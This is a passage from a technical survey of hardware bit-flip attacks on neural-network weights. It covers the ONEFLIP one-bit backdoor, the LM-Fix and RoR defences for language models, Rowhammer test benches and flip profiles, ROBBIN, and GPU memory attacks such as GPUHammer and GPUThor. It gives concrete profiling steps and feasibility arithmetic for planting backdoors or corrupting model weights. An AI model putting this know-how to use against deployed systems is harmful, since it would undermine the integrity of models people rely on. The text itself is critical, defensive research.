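Some researchers release the altered model itself. ONEFLIP, from Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, uses one flip to plant a backdoor in an image classifier. The classifier works normally until an image contains a certain pattern, the trigger, and then it gives the class the attacker chose. The artifact includes a clean ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, an altered copy, the program that creates more altered copies, and a scoring script. A replay takes about ten minutes:

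1. Run the script on the clean model. It should classify about 86.43 per cent of the test images correctly.
2. Look at the flipped weight, which the script prints in binary before and after the change. Exactly one exponent bit goes from 0 to 1, which multiplies the weight by 16, from about 0.107 to 1.71.
3. Compare the scores of the altered model with the expected ones. It should get about 86.40 per cent of normal images right, and the trigger should work on 100 per cent of the images that contain it.

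The script shows only that the named weight changed by one bit, so a careful team would also compare all the weights in the two files to confirm that nothing else changed. The file names help because the program includes the location of the flip in the name of each altered model it creates.

The drop from 86.43 to 86.40 per cent is three images out of 10,000, so accuracy on normal images would never reveal the backdoor. A longer replay takes about two hours of computing and creates a set of altered models from the clean one. Their triggers should work 99.96 per cent of the time on average. However, the program saves only models that pass a minimum success rate on the first batch of test images, so this average describes the attacks that worked, not the chance that an arbitrary flip of this kind creates a backdoor. The final score also includes that first batch, though it is a small part of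 the test set.

A successful replay confirms that this one-bit change has the stated effect on this ResNet-18. In the ACM's terms, the result is then reproducible but not yet replicated. ONEFLIP's other three combinations of dataset and network, including one with a vision transformer, need separate tests.

The replay doesn't test the hardware. Li and colleagues say that their artifact covers only the offline stage, and they refer to Blacksmith, an existing tool, for the Rowhammer stage. The altered file can't show that a memory module has a cell that flips from 0 to 1 in the right place, or that an attacker can put the classifier's data there. The file also contains no collateral flips. Someone with a flip profile of a real module could estimate how often a suitable cell exists, and could add the likely collateral flips to the file before scoring it again.

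### Whether the attacker knew of the defence

Tahmasivand and colleagues tested LM-Fix only against attacks designed for unprotected models, which can make a defence look perfect. After each reply, LM-Fix runs a fixed test prompt through the model and compares the last layer's output with a stored copy. If the two differ at all, it searches for the damaged weights and restores them using extra stored data.

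The tests of LM-Fix used 500,000 random single-bit flips in each of ten combinations of model and number format. With a 200-token test prompt, LM-Fix detected 91.1 to 99.8 per cent of them. The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of more than 94 per cent, but five of the ten results are below that. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits of a weight and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. A 1,000-token prompt raised detection to between 96.8 and 99.9 per cent but slowed the models by 3.5 to 28.9 per cent.

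LM-Fix tests its defence against deliberate attacks by replaying PrisonBreak and an earlier attack by members of the same team on one 3-billion-weight Llama model, with 5 to 25 flips. It detected and repaired every case. The attacker has full access to the model, but neither attack was adapted to LM-Fix. The test shows convincingly that the defence stops these existing attacks on that model.

An attacker who knew about LM-Fix would look for damage that its test prompt doesn't reveal. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the test prompt may not activate every expert, so LM-Fix could miss a flip in an inactive one. Running the test prompt also wouldn't read another user's cached system prompt, where Yamamoto and Matsuura placed their flips.

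Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, start from the observation that a few activation channels carry far larger values than the rest. In one small model, a channel reached about 6 while its neighbours stayed within about 0.2 of zero. An error in a weight is multiplied by the activation it meets, so the same flip does about 30 times as much immediate damage in that channel. Their defence, RoR, mixes the channels with a matrix *Q* and undoes the mixing in the weights:

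*XW* = (*XQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*W*).

Here *X* holds the activations and *W* the weights. *Q* is orthogonal, so *Q* times its transpose *Q*ᵀ is the identity matrix, and the product doesn't change apart from rounding. A value of 6 spread evenly over 1,024 channels shrinks to about 0.19 in each. The model needs no retraining, but reading a prompt takes 5.2 to 14.1 per cent longer.

Liu and Chen tested three levels of attacker knowledge:

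- **Random flips.** The attacker knows nothing. In 1,000 trials on each of four models, RoR had no failures, which they define as a perplexity above 100. This is clear evidence for Qwen2.5-7B, which failed in 3.4 per cent of trials without protection. The other three failed only once or twice in 1,000 trials, so having no failures could be luck.
- **Known weights.** The attacker has the protected weights and their gradients but doesn't know how the defence is set up. Unprotected models failed after 2 to 18 flips. With RoR, two of the eight models failed after 79 and 99 flips, and six survived all 100.
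- **Known defence.** The attacker also knows the defence and its settings. Recreating a particular one-flip failure then took thousands of flips.

In the test with known weights, Liu and Chen repeated the search on each protected model instead of reusing flips found on the unprotected one, which makes the test stronger. The test with full knowledge is narrower because it measures how hard it is to bring back an old failure, while a real attacker could look for a new one. QuaRot, an older rotation method designed to improve quantization, also had no failures in the random test and survived 100 chosen flips on five models. Much of the protection may therefore come from rotation in general.

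In all three tests, the attacker could flip only the INT8 weights of the linear layers. Liu and Chen acknowledge that this leaves out the normalization weights, the scaling factors and the defence's own data. CoarseHammer attacks normalization weights, so RoR's results don't apply to it. Abumandour and colleagues tested their attack against two other defences, Ranger and DeepDyve. Ranger limits activations to their usual range and made no difference to the attack's success rate. DeepDyve compares the model's answers with those of a smaller checker model, and Abumandour and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew about the checker and damaged it too. DeepDyve then flagged more than 96 per cent of inputs, but it couldn't restore the right answers because it repeats the computation on the same damaged model.

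RoR's code is public, so another team could protect an open-weight model with it and flip bits in the normalization weights.

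## Test benches and released records of real bit flips

A search such as SBFA assumes that any bit it selects can be flipped in memory. Researchers find out which bits flip in real memory by hammering it on programmable testers or ordinary computers. For small devices, they also use glitching rigs, which disturb a chip from outside. These test benches differ mainly in how much the researcher controls.

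| Bench | What the researcher controls | What the researcher observes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable memory tester | Every memory command, its timing, the stored data and the temperature | The exact cells that flipped | No operating system or model runs on it |
| Ordinary computer under Rowhammer | Which addresses the software reads and what data it stores | Flips at addresses the software can read back | The machine decides on refresh, error correction and address mapping |
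| Glitching rig | The place, strength and moment of a pulse | The chip's contents before and after | One pulse can corrupt a large part of the chip |

### Programmable memory testers

In an ordinary computer, the memory controller opens each row of memory and always follows the timing rules of the memory standard. A programmable tester replaces the controller with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. In *Retrospective*, Mutlu (2023) recalls that his group built such a tester in 2011 and 2012 and began studying Rowhammer with it in the summer of 2012. The group, SAFARI, which is now at ETH Zurich, later released the designs as SoftMC and DRAM Bender.

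*DRAM Bender* (Olgun, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) describes the newer tester, which can send commands to DDR3 and DDR4 memory in any order and, for DDR4, as little as 1.5 nanoseconds apart. Heaters on both sides of the module control its temperature. Over 24 hours, readings on three set-ups stayed within 0.2 degrees of the 80 °C target, although the equipment itself may be off by up to 1.1 degrees. For Rowhammer tests, the researchers switch off ECC and refresh, which also disables the chip's own Rowhammer protection. A flip on this tester therefore shows that a cell is weak, but a working computer might still prevent the flip.

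Older testers are more limited. SoftMC handles only DDR3 and needs a circuit board that is no longer sold, and the LiteX Rowhammer Tester must leave at least 10 nanoseconds between commands. None of the three supported DDR5 in 2022. Antmicro's *Open source data center RDIMM DDR5 tester for memory vulnerability research* (2023) describes an open-source tester for DDR5 server modules.

Olgun and colleagues used DRAM Bender to test whether the data in neighbouring rows affects which bits flip. SoftMC can only fill a row with one repeated byte, which allows 256 patterns, while DRAM Bender can write any sequence of 512 bits. The researchers compared SoftMC's 256 patterns with 256 random 512-bit patterns on one DDR4 module each from Micron, Hynix and Samsung, at 50 °C. In each module, they hammered 24 rows and checked one 512-bit block in each. They filled the tested rows once with zeros and once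 with ones, ran the test 100 times, and counted every cell that flipped at least once. In every row, the random patterns flipped at least one cell that none of SoftMC's patterns had flipped.

A cell missing from a record may therefore still flip next to different data. Olgun and colleagues give no totals, so it is less clear how many cells the older patterns miss. Some weak cells flip only occasionally, so a few may have appeared in only one set of runs by chance. Running the older patterns twice and comparing the results would have shown how often that happens.

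The flip count also depends on the order in which the tester activates the rows, so it means little unless the paper gives the access pattern. With a million activations in total, the hammered rows of the Micron module averaged 31.9 flips in one order and 314.8 in another.

### Rowhammer on ordinary computers

On an ordinary computer, a Rowhammer attack has to run in software while refresh and the memory's protections are active. The software must also work out which addresses are in neighbouring rows.

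For *FLIPPYRAM* (2026), Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues tested far more computers than earlier studies had. They put an automatic Rowhammer test on about 3,000 USB sticks, handed them out at conferences, and also offered the test online. Between 30 December 2024 and 30 June 2025, volunteers uploaded 1,006 datasets from 822 computers. Bit flips appeared in 126 datasets (12.5 per cent) from 93 computers. All the flips were in DDR3 or DDR4 memory.

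The first Rowhammer study, which used an FPGA tester, found flips in 110 of 129 modules. The much lower share in FLIPPYRAM may understate how many computers are vulnerable. In 553 datasets the software couldn't work out the address mapping, which five of its seven hammering tools need to run. An attacker who spent weeks on one machine might well succeed where an automatic test failed. The volunteers were also disproportionately security researchers and students, so their computers may not be typical.

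### A pulse through a memory chip

In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) used a glitching rig to compare number formats. They mounted an electromagnetic pulse generator on a cheap 3D printer, which moved a 4-millimetre coil over a 4-megabyte memory chip. To find the most sensitive spot, they tried 800 positions. At each one they filled the chip with random bytes, fired a single pulse and read the bytes back. At the best position, one pulse corrupted about 15 per cent of the bytes, or some 600,000.

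They then divided the weights of four image classifiers, each in four formats, into 4-megabyte chunks to fit the chip, and replaced one chunk at a time with a corrupted copy. This produced 352 altered models, which they scored on 4,096 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes. In both floating-point formats, the accuracy of the three ResNet models fell to about 0.1 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of some of the other models when the corrupted chunk came from the front, middle or back of the network.

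| Network and format | Undamaged | Front | Middle | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, INT8 | 68.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-50, INT8 | 75.2 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-50, INT4 | 74.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 22.2 |
| VGG-11, FP32 | 68.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| VGG-11, FP16 | 68.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 62.8 |
| VGG-11, INT8 | 68.2 | 0.2 | 68.1 | 54.1 |
| VGG-11, INT4 | 68.2 | 0.1 | 65.0 | 20.2 |

(The last FP16 chunk of VGG-11 was only 1.4 megabytes, which probably helps to explain its high score.)

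Breier and colleagues conclude that INT8 offers the best balance between accuracy and resistance to pulses, because a corrupted integer can't leave its range. INT8 scored better than FP32 even though an INT8 chunk holds four times as many weights as an FP32 chunk of the same size.

But the way this chip failed may have favoured integer models. The pulse often set whole bytes to 11111111 or 11111110. A 32-bit floating-point number made of such bytes is either invalid or around 10^38 in size. In the signed INT8 format, the same bytes stand for −1 and −2, which are tiny in a range from −128 to 127. A chip whose faults produce other values might harm integer models much more.

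VGG-11 also had an advantage over the smaller networks because each pulse damaged a much smaller share of it. One chunk is about a third of ResNet-18 in INT8 but only a thirty-second of VGG-11.

The memory faults were real, but the networks ran on a desktop graphics card. The experiment therefore shows what happens when stored weights are corrupted, but not what a pulse would do to a small device during a computation. In the paper's abstract, "single fault injection" means one pulse, which is very different from one flipped bit.

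### How a flip profile is made

Making a flip profile with Rowhammer takes five steps:

1. Work out which addresses lie in neighbouring rows.
2. Fill the row under test with known data. Zeros reveal cells that flip from 0 to 1, and ones reveal cells that flip from 1 to 0.
3. Hammer the neighbouring rows.
4. Read the row back and record the place and direction of each flip, along with the test conditions.
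5. Repeat the test, because some cells don't flip every time.

Testers can easily misidentify which rows are neighbours. Tatar, Giuffrida and colleagues (2018), in *Defeating Software Mitigations Against Rowhammer*, found that memory controllers often map addresses to rows in a complicated order and that some modules rearrange the rows again internally. By modelling both mappings, they produced flips on modules that earlier researchers had reported as safe.

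They also addressed the problem that the same cell can have different addresses in different computers. Their model identifies a cell by its place in the hardware: the channel, module, rank, bank, row and column. (A rank is a set of chips that work together, and a bank is a section of a chip that works independently.)

A researcher can use a profile to simulate an attack without hammering real memory. Tatar and colleagues wrote a simulator that reads profiles, which they call flip tables, and used it to evaluate several published Rowhammer exploits. A defender can also use a profile to keep important data away from weak cells.

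### Which profiles are public

Tatar and colleagues released their tools and flip tables as Hammertime. Each table gives the location and direction of the flips on one system. VUSec's *Hammertime*, the project page of their research group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, links to a separate repository of profiles "captured on vulnerable hardware" and offers a script that keeps only the flips common to several runs. An older copy of the project, hanyrax's *Hammertime*, calls the tables example profiles.

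Both descriptions suggest that the collection consists of modules whose bits are known to flip, so it can be used to test whether an attack would work on a vulnerable module, but not to estimate how common such modules are. The project page doesn't give the number of modules. It links to a licence without naming it, so anyone who wants to republish the tables should check that the licence covers the data as well as the code.

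FLIPPYRAM's 1,006 datasets contain 789,306 flips and show how often flips occur on volunteers' computers. For each run, the software logged the processor and memory modules, the output and running time of each tool, and the physical address of every flip. It can't identify which module a flip came from if a computer has several.

Heckel and colleagues keep their raw data private because the volunteers did not consent to sharing it. The data could also identify a computer, and the addresses of weak cells could help an attacker. The FLIPPYRAM software is open source, so other researchers can use it to collect their own data.

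The SAFARI group has released data from its DRAM test benches. *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (2025) reports tests of DDR4 chips and describes its infrastructure, code and data as open source, although the terms of reuse depend on the repository. It found that bit flips in real chips do not fit the physical mechanisms researchers had proposed, so a profile calculated from theory cannot yet replace a measured one.

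### How often memory offers the right cell

Even without a profile, simple arithmetic can show whether an attack claim is plausible. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 0.05 per cent of memory cells that Rowhammer can flip. At that rate, a 4-kibibyte page, which has 32,768 bits, would contain about 16 such cells on average.

If the weak cells are spread evenly and an attack needs one at a particular position in a page, on average one page in 2,000 has a weak cell there, and 2,000 pages take up only 8 megabytes. If the attack needs weak cells at two particular positions in the same page, the share of suitable pages is 0.0005 × 0.0005, or one in 4 million. That many pages take up about 16 gigabytes, which is as much memory as many desktop computers have.

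These figures don't account for the direction of each flip. If half of the weak cells flip from 0 to 1 and the other half from 1 to 0, each required flip is half as likely. The result also depends heavily on the share of weak cells. Abumandour and colleagues cited a median of 33 weak cells per million in 40 DDR4 modules, about a fifteenth of the figure in *ROBBIN*.

| Assumption | Memory needed for one position | Memory needed for two positions in one page |
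|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of cells are weak | 8 megabytes | 16 gigabytes |
| 0.05%, and the direction must match | 16 megabytes | 66 gigabytes |
| 33 per million, ignoring direction | 124 megabytes | 3.8 terabytes |

These amounts of memory contain one suitable page on average, so there is a 37 per cent chance of finding none. A 95 per cent chance of finding at least one requires three times as much.

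Flipping two bits in different pages of the model is far easier than flipping two in the same page, because the attacker can look for a suitable memory page for each bit separately. An earlier backdoor attack, Don't Knock, flips at most one bit per page for this reason. An attack paper should therefore report how many of its chosen bits share a page as well as the total number of flips.

The assumption that weak cells are spread evenly is doubtful. With an even spread and an average of about 16 weak cells per page, almost every page would have some. Yet in the three modules that Roy and colleagues tested, between 39 and 93 per cent of the pages showed no flips, while some had dozens. This clustering makes it easier to find two required cells in one page, but such a page will also have more collateral flips.

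### Testing an attack against a profile

A profile gives a better answer than the formula because it shows where the weak cells are. ONEFLIP, the one-flip backdoor, is a convenient example. It needs one exponent bit of one weight to go from 0 to 1. A researcher with a clean model, the altered model and a profile could test the claim as follows:

1. Find the position of the required bit within its page of weights.
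2. Count the memory pages in the profile that have a cell at that position which flips from 0 to 1.
3. For each of those pages, apply all of the recorded flips to a copy of the clean model. A cell that flips from 0 to 1 has no effect if the model stores a 1 there.
4. Score each copy on normal images and on images with the trigger.

The result is the share of memory pages on which the backdoor would work when collateral flips are included. This share still comes from a simulation, which assumes the attacker can get the weights into the chosen page.

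Collateral flips are likely to matter. At 0.05 per cent, a suitable page has about 16 other weak cells, of which perhaps eight flip from 0 to 1. In FP32, one bit in 32 is a top exponent bit, which is normally 0. The chance that at least one of the eight cells falls on such a bit is

1 − (31/32)^8 ≈ 0.22.

So on more than a fifth of the suitable pages, an unintended flip would multiply some weight by 2^128 and probably wreck the classifier. An attacker with a profile can avoid these pages, but one who looks only for the required cell can't.

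### ROBBIN and collateral flips

Roy and colleagues designed their attack, ROBBIN, around this problem. It starts with a profile of the target memory module and looks for pages whose combined flips would plant a backdoor in an image classifier. It applies all of a page's recorded flips to the model, including those that don't help the attack, and rejects the page if accuracy on normal images falls too far.

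Roy and colleagues ran their experiments on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-8700 processor and three 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules. They profiled about 262,000 pages (roughly one gigabyte) of each module and found bit flips in 7.1 per cent of the pages for SK Hynix, 36.7 per cent for Micron and 60.9 per cent for Samsung. Their targets were ResNet-20 and VGG-16, two small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, in FP32 and INT8.

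They also ran ONEFLIP and Don't Knock with the same three profiles. ONEFLIP did well with ResNet-20 on the SK Hynix module, which has the fewest weak pages. The table gives ONEFLIP's other FP32 results as percentages. Without flips, ResNet-20 gets 90.2 per cent of normal images right and VGG-16 gets 93.3 per cent.

| Network and module | Normal images right | Trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, Micron | 77.7 | 83.2 |
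| ResNet-20, Samsung | 64.2 | 66.7 |
| VGG-16, SK Hynix | 75.2 | 77.3 |
| VGG-16, Micron | 52.5 | 85.6 |
| VGG-16, Samsung | 66.7 | 70.1 |

ONEFLIP's released ResNet-18 lost only 0.03 points of accuracy in the replay because the altered file contained only one flip. Collateral flips would make the same kind of attack obvious to anyone who checked the model's accuracy. ROBBIN kept accuracy at or above about 85 per cent in FP32, and its trigger worked at least about 90 per cent of the time on all three modules.

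A 4-kibibyte memory page holds 1,024 FP32 weights whatever the size of the model, so Roy and colleagues can't be right to suggest that VGG-16 suffers more because each page holds more of its weights. The number of weak pages doesn't explain the damage either, because VGG-16 lost more accuracy on the Micron module than on the Samsung one.

In INT8 VGG-16 on the Micron module, Don't Knock hammered 112 pages and caused 3,409 flips. It plans only one flip per page, so about 97 per cent of the flips were unintended. Accuracy on normal images still averaged close to 92 per cent across the three modules, which suggests that INT8 VGG-16 tolerates stray flips well. The trigger worked only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with more than 90 per cent for ROBBIN.

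The success rates need a baseline, because the trigger, an optimized patch covering about a tenth of the image, can fool a model with no flipped bits. On an unaltered ResNet-20, it produced the attacker's chosen answer 49 per cent of the time in FP32 and 62 per cent in INT8. On the Micron module, ROBBIN raised these rates to 90 and 95 per cent, so the flips added 41 and 33 percentage points. ONEFLIP's 66.7 per cent with ResNet-20 on the Samsung module is also less impressive against a baseline of 49 per cent.

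These baselines come from a test of a defence in which Roy and colleagues kept the model's weights out of all the vulnerable pages. Accuracy returned to 91 per cent, and the trigger worked no better than on an unaltered model. The defence makes 7 to 61 per cent of the pages unavailable to the model. It also requires a complete profile of the weak cells, and Olgun and colleagues' experiment shows how easily a test can miss some.

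Roy and colleagues also attacked an INT8 ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The trigger worked 97.7 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell from 88.8 to 84.9 per cent. The starting accuracy is surprisingly high, since Breier and colleagues measured 75.2 per cent for the same architecture and format. The two teams may have used different test images or counted correct answers differently.

ROBBIN is stronger evidence than a software attack because the researchers caused the flips in real memory. But they had full control of the desktop they used, and they didn't test any language model. They also extend their claim to cloud servers where the attacker is an ordinary user who can profile the memory in advance, which they didn't test. They have published ROBBIN's code, but they don't mention in the paper releasing the three profiles, which are needed to rerun the same search.

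### Why a profile does not transfer

Small differences in manufacturing determine which cells are weak, so bits flip in different places in two modules with the same part number. *FP-Rowhammer* (2023) reports tests of 36 DDR4 modules in which every 2-megabyte stretch of memory had its own set of flips, with an average of 711 per stretch, or about 42 per million bits. The sets differ enough that the researchers propose using them to identify individual devices.

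Two modules should have very few weak cells in the same positions. At 33 weak cells per million, one gibibyte contains about 283,000. If a second module has the same number in unrelated places, only about nine positions will be weak in both. A list of flips from one module is therefore almost useless for predicting which bits will flip in another.

General properties of a profile, such as the number of flips and their direction, may not transfer either. *Are We Susceptible to Rowhammer?* (2020), a study of memory for cloud servers, found far more flips per row in modules from one manufacturer than in those from two others. Most of those flips were from 1 to 0, whereas the two directions were almost equally common on the old DDR3 memory that Guo and colleagues tested. An attack that needs an exponent bit to go from 0 to 1 could look easy with one profile and nearly impossible with another,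 so a convincing test would use profiles from several manufacturers. Even those would be a poor guide to the memory on graphics cards, which other researchers have profiled separately.

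## Bit flips in GPU memory: a claim, its released code and later checks

Many workstation graphics cards use GDDR6, a type of DRAM built for high data rates. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips in GDDR6 and used them to ruin image classifiers. They released their code, and other researchers have since run it on more cards and built stronger attacks, so the paper's claim is now one of the better-checked in this field.

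### Eight flips on one card

Lin and colleagues switched off ECC and hammered four memory banks on each of three Nvidia cards, for 30 hours per bank. They found eight bit flips on an RTX A6000 workstation card, with at least one in every bank, and none on an A100 server card or a laptop RTX 3080.

They then attacked five image classifiers with FP16 weights on the A6000. The attacking program shared the card with the classifier and arranged for the classifier's weights to land on a weak cell. They used four of the eight flips, all from 0 to 1. For each flip and model, they made 50 attempts, targeting a different weight each time, and reported the lowest accuracy.

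Two of the four flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight. They cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.3 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, which is no better than guessing among a thousand classes. The other two hit mantissa bits, and no model's accuracy fell by as much as 0.1 percentage points.

This is expected from FP16 arithmetic, but the researchers were also fairly lucky. If flips fall evenly across the 16 bit positions of an FP16 number, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of a card's eight flips will hit the top exponent bit. In 32-bit weights, none of the eight flips fell on the top exponent bit, which limited the damage.

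Unlike most attack papers, GPUHammer tests the hardware and the model together, by causing real bit flips in the weights of a running classifier. However, all the serious damage came from two weak memory cells in one card, and the experiment did not test a language model.

### Rerunning the released code

The artifact appendix by Lin and colleagues gives reviewers one script that repeats the main experiments in about three and a half days.

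| Step | Running time | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Find which addresses share a memory bank | 1 day | Lists of addresses for the later steps |
| Hammer the four banks | 1 day | Some or all of the eight flips |
| Measure how easily the bits flip | 5 hours | 12,000 to 16,000 activations for each flip |
| Attack the five classifiers | 1.5 days | A relative accuracy drop of 99 per cent |

A reviewer needs an RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of memory and shouldn't use one that is also used for sensitive work. According to the appendix, the reviewer may see only some of the eight flips, because the script limits the number of attempts on each row to save time. The appendix includes sample outputs in case the reviewer's tables are incomplete. These show what a full result looks like, but they are the authors' results and can't replace the reviewer's.

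The appendix sets no minimum number of flips, so it is hard to say when a rerun has failed. One flip confirms that the card is vulnerable, but a reviewer who sees three flips has learned little about whether eight was the right count.

The eight flips are also specific to one card, and another A6000 would have different weak cells. The appendix describes one program as "already installed on our machine", so the reviewers probably logged in to the authors' computer.

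### The same method on other cards

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues ran GPUHammer's code on their own A6000 and found 11 flips in four banks. Their improved method, which hammers the rows on both sides of the target and works on several banks at once, produced 379 flips in the same four banks. Of these, 347 went from 0 to 1, the direction that does the most harm to floating-point weights.

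They then tested 25 cards, all with Samsung memory. Sixteen of the 17 A6000 cards produced flips. The other A6000 and all eight cards of a newer model, the RTX 6000 Ada, produced none. The table gives the results for the 16 vulnerable cards, with flip counts calculated from the published hourly rates.

| Card | GPUHammer's method: flips in about 30 hours | GDDRHammer: flips in 6 hours | GDDRHammer: flips per gigabyte |
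|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 62 | 2,091 |
| 2 | 13 | 8 | 321 |
| 3 | 26 | 20 | 810 |
| 4 | 62 | 123 | 4,051 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | 368 |
| 6 | 35 | 26 | 1,050 |
| 7 | 13 | 10 | 337 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 | 233 |
| 9 | 16 | 19 | 597 |
| 10 | 35 | 39 | 1,252 |
| 11 | 18 | 9 | 454 |
| 12 | 24 | 18 | 812 |
| 13 | 12 | 22 | 985 |
| 14 | 12 | 16 | 668 |
| 15 | 8 | 15 | 618 |
| 16 | 11 | 43 | 1,859 |

GPUHammer's method worked on all 16 cards and found between 6 and 62 flips, so the original eight were near the low end of that range. In the ACM's terms, an independent team reproduced the central hardware claim with GPUHammer's artifact. The team used different cards, which makes the result much stronger evidence than a rerun on the original one. Hu and colleagues did not repeat the attack on the classifiers.

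The figures in the last column are extrapolations. Dividing the flips by the density shows that each six-hour run covered only about 20 to 32 megabytes, because the program chose rows at random. The 16 cards average 1,032 flips per gigabyte. An A6000 has eight banks per gigabyte, which gives the 129 flips per bank in the paper's abstract, an estimate because no run in this survey covered a whole bank.

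It may also be too high. The random sample from card 16 gives 1,859 flips per gigabyte, but Hu and colleagues found 379 flips in four complete banks, or 758 per gigabyte, on what appears to be the same card. They hammered six banks at once in the survey, which may explain part of the difference.

The size of the improvement over GPUHammer also depends on which cards are compared. The 64-fold increase claimed in the abstract is 129 flips per bank divided by the two per bank that GPUHammer found on another group's card. On the card where Hu and colleagues swept the same banks with both methods, the increase was 34-fold. The cards also rank differently under the two methods. Card 16 is third for GDDRHammer but 13th for GPUHammer.

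The groups agree closely on how many activations it takes to flip a bit when hammering on one side of the target. The Toronto researchers needed at least 12,300 on their A6000, and Hu and colleagues needed about 13,000. Hammering on both sides lowered this to 8,500. The number of activations a weak cell needs is easier to compare between laboratories than the number of weak cells found, which depends on the card, the method and the running time.

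### Hammering harder

GDDR6 has a built-in defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours before a bit flips. Attackers evade it by also activating decoy rows. GPUHammer and GDDRHammer activate the decoys as often as the rows that do the damage, which wastes most of the available time.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to hammer the damaging rows harder than the decoys. The GPUHammer team wrote the paper with a fourth researcher, Aditya Rajeev. They hammered four banks on each of four cards for 24 hours per bank, with ECC off, and ran GPUHammer's method on the same cards for comparison.

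| Card | GPUHammer's method: flips | GPUThor: flips | Increase | GPUThor: flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 790-fold | 72,768 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 987-fold | 75,024 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 143-fold | 377,552 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 2,602-fold | 114,488 |

These counts come from complete banks and are far larger than any in the earlier papers. The A5000 has about 44 weak cells per million bits, compared with the median of 33 per million that Abumandour and colleagues cite for desktop DDR4 modules. GDDR6 had seemed highly resistant mainly because the first attacks on it were weak.

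The paper's headline figure of up to 23,500 times more flips compares GPUThor on the A5000 with GPUHammer's original result on an A6000. On the A5000, the old method already found 658 flips, so the increase was 143-fold. If the team had started with this card in 2025, its first paper would probably have reported hundreds of flips instead of eight. One card of each model is too few to show that A5000s are generally more vulnerable, since flip counts on the A6000 cards in GDDRHammer's survey differed tenfold with the old method.

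Another attack, GeForge, reported 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000. The A6000 total is much higher than GPUHammer's eight mainly because it covers more memory. The GPUThor paper by Lin and colleagues puts GeForge's result on the A6000 at 2.2 flips per bank, so the 202 flips must come from about 90 banks. GPUHammer found two per bank.

### What "no flips" shows

GPUHammer reports no bit flips on the A100 or the RTX 3080, but this does not show that they are safe. The A6000 also produced no flips in the first tests by Lin and colleagues, until they changed the spacing between the hammered rows. Even then, patterns of 8, 12 and 16 rows had no effect, so a team that stopped after trying those would have reported that the A6000 was immune.

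A stronger method can also fail because of how the GPU handles memory requests. Hu and colleagues tried hammering the damaging rows more often than the decoys and got fewer flips, so they concluded that equal hammering was best. GPUThor later reported far more flips from the same kind of change, after finding that the GPU often merges repeated requests, so many of the extra accesses never reach the memory chips. The paper suggests that merging may also have weakened GeForge, which was meant to hammer unequally. This inference is reasonable but indirect, since it rests on GPUThor's own tests of merging and on GeForge's low flip count.

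Several explanations fit the A100's result. Its memory, HBM2e, is built differently from GDDR6 and may need more activations or have a better defence. It also has ECC inside the memory chips, which could hide single flips. GPUHammer could not determine which of these is responsible. It cites tests in which other researchers flipped bits in HBM2, an earlier version of this memory, after about 20,000 activations using a programmable tester. GPUThor also produced no flips on cards with HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 memory, though its patterns were designed around the defence in older GDDR6.

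The eight RTX 6000 Ada cards are better evidence than a single A100, and Hu and colleagues adjusted their timing for these cards and tried several patterns. Even if the eight were a random sample, though, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the share of such cards vulnerable to the same method would be 31 per cent. The sample sets no limit on what a better method could do.

A negative result is more convincing with a positive control, in which the same code produces flips on a card already known to be vulnerable. Without one, readers can't tell a resistant card from a broken program. The control has limits, since a program that works on one kind of memory may not work on another.

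### From any weak cell to a chosen bit

GPUHammer could ruin a classifier with very few bit flips because almost any weight was a suitable target. SBFA, TFL and similar attacks need to flip particular bits, so whether a card has suitable weak cells for them depends on how precisely the attacker can control the model's position in memory.

Suppose that the attacker can shift the model in steps of *s* bytes. Each step contains 8*s* bits, and a weak cell is useful only if its position within a step matches that of the chosen bit. A card with *N* evenly spread weak cells therefore has about

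*N* / (8*s*)

useful ones. The memory manager in GPUHammer's experiment allows steps of 256 bytes. At GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips per gigabyte, a 48-gigabyte A6000 would have 768 weak cells, and the expected number of useful ones is only 0.4. At GPUThor's rate it would have about 5.5 million weak cells, of which some 2,700 would be useful. But if the attacker can move the model only in steps of 2 megabytes, the default page size on these cards, the expected number falls to 0.3 even with GPUThor.

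These estimates ignore the direction of the flips and assume that the whole card resembles the tested banks. An attacker would also have to find the weak cells first. At 24 hours per bank, profiling all 384 banks of an A6000 one at a time would take more than a year, although a partial search could be enough when useful cells are common. GPUThor removes the objection that weak cells are too scarce for targeted attacks on models in GPU memory, but only where the attacker has fine control over memory placement.

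GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUThor instead corrupt page tables, which record what part of memory each program may use. An attacker who succeeds can read and write all of the GPU's memory, and could therefore change any weight without finding a weak cell beneath it. The GDDRHammer and GPUThor papers demonstrate this control of memory but do not use it to alter a model.

### Flips that error correction misses

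After GPUHammer, Nvidia published an advisory that mainly recommended switching on ECC, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* (2025). GPUHammer found that ECC slowed machine-learning programs on an A6000 by 3 to 10 per cent. ECC also takes up about 6 per cent of the memory. It would have stopped the attack, because every flip GPUHammer found was the only one in its row.

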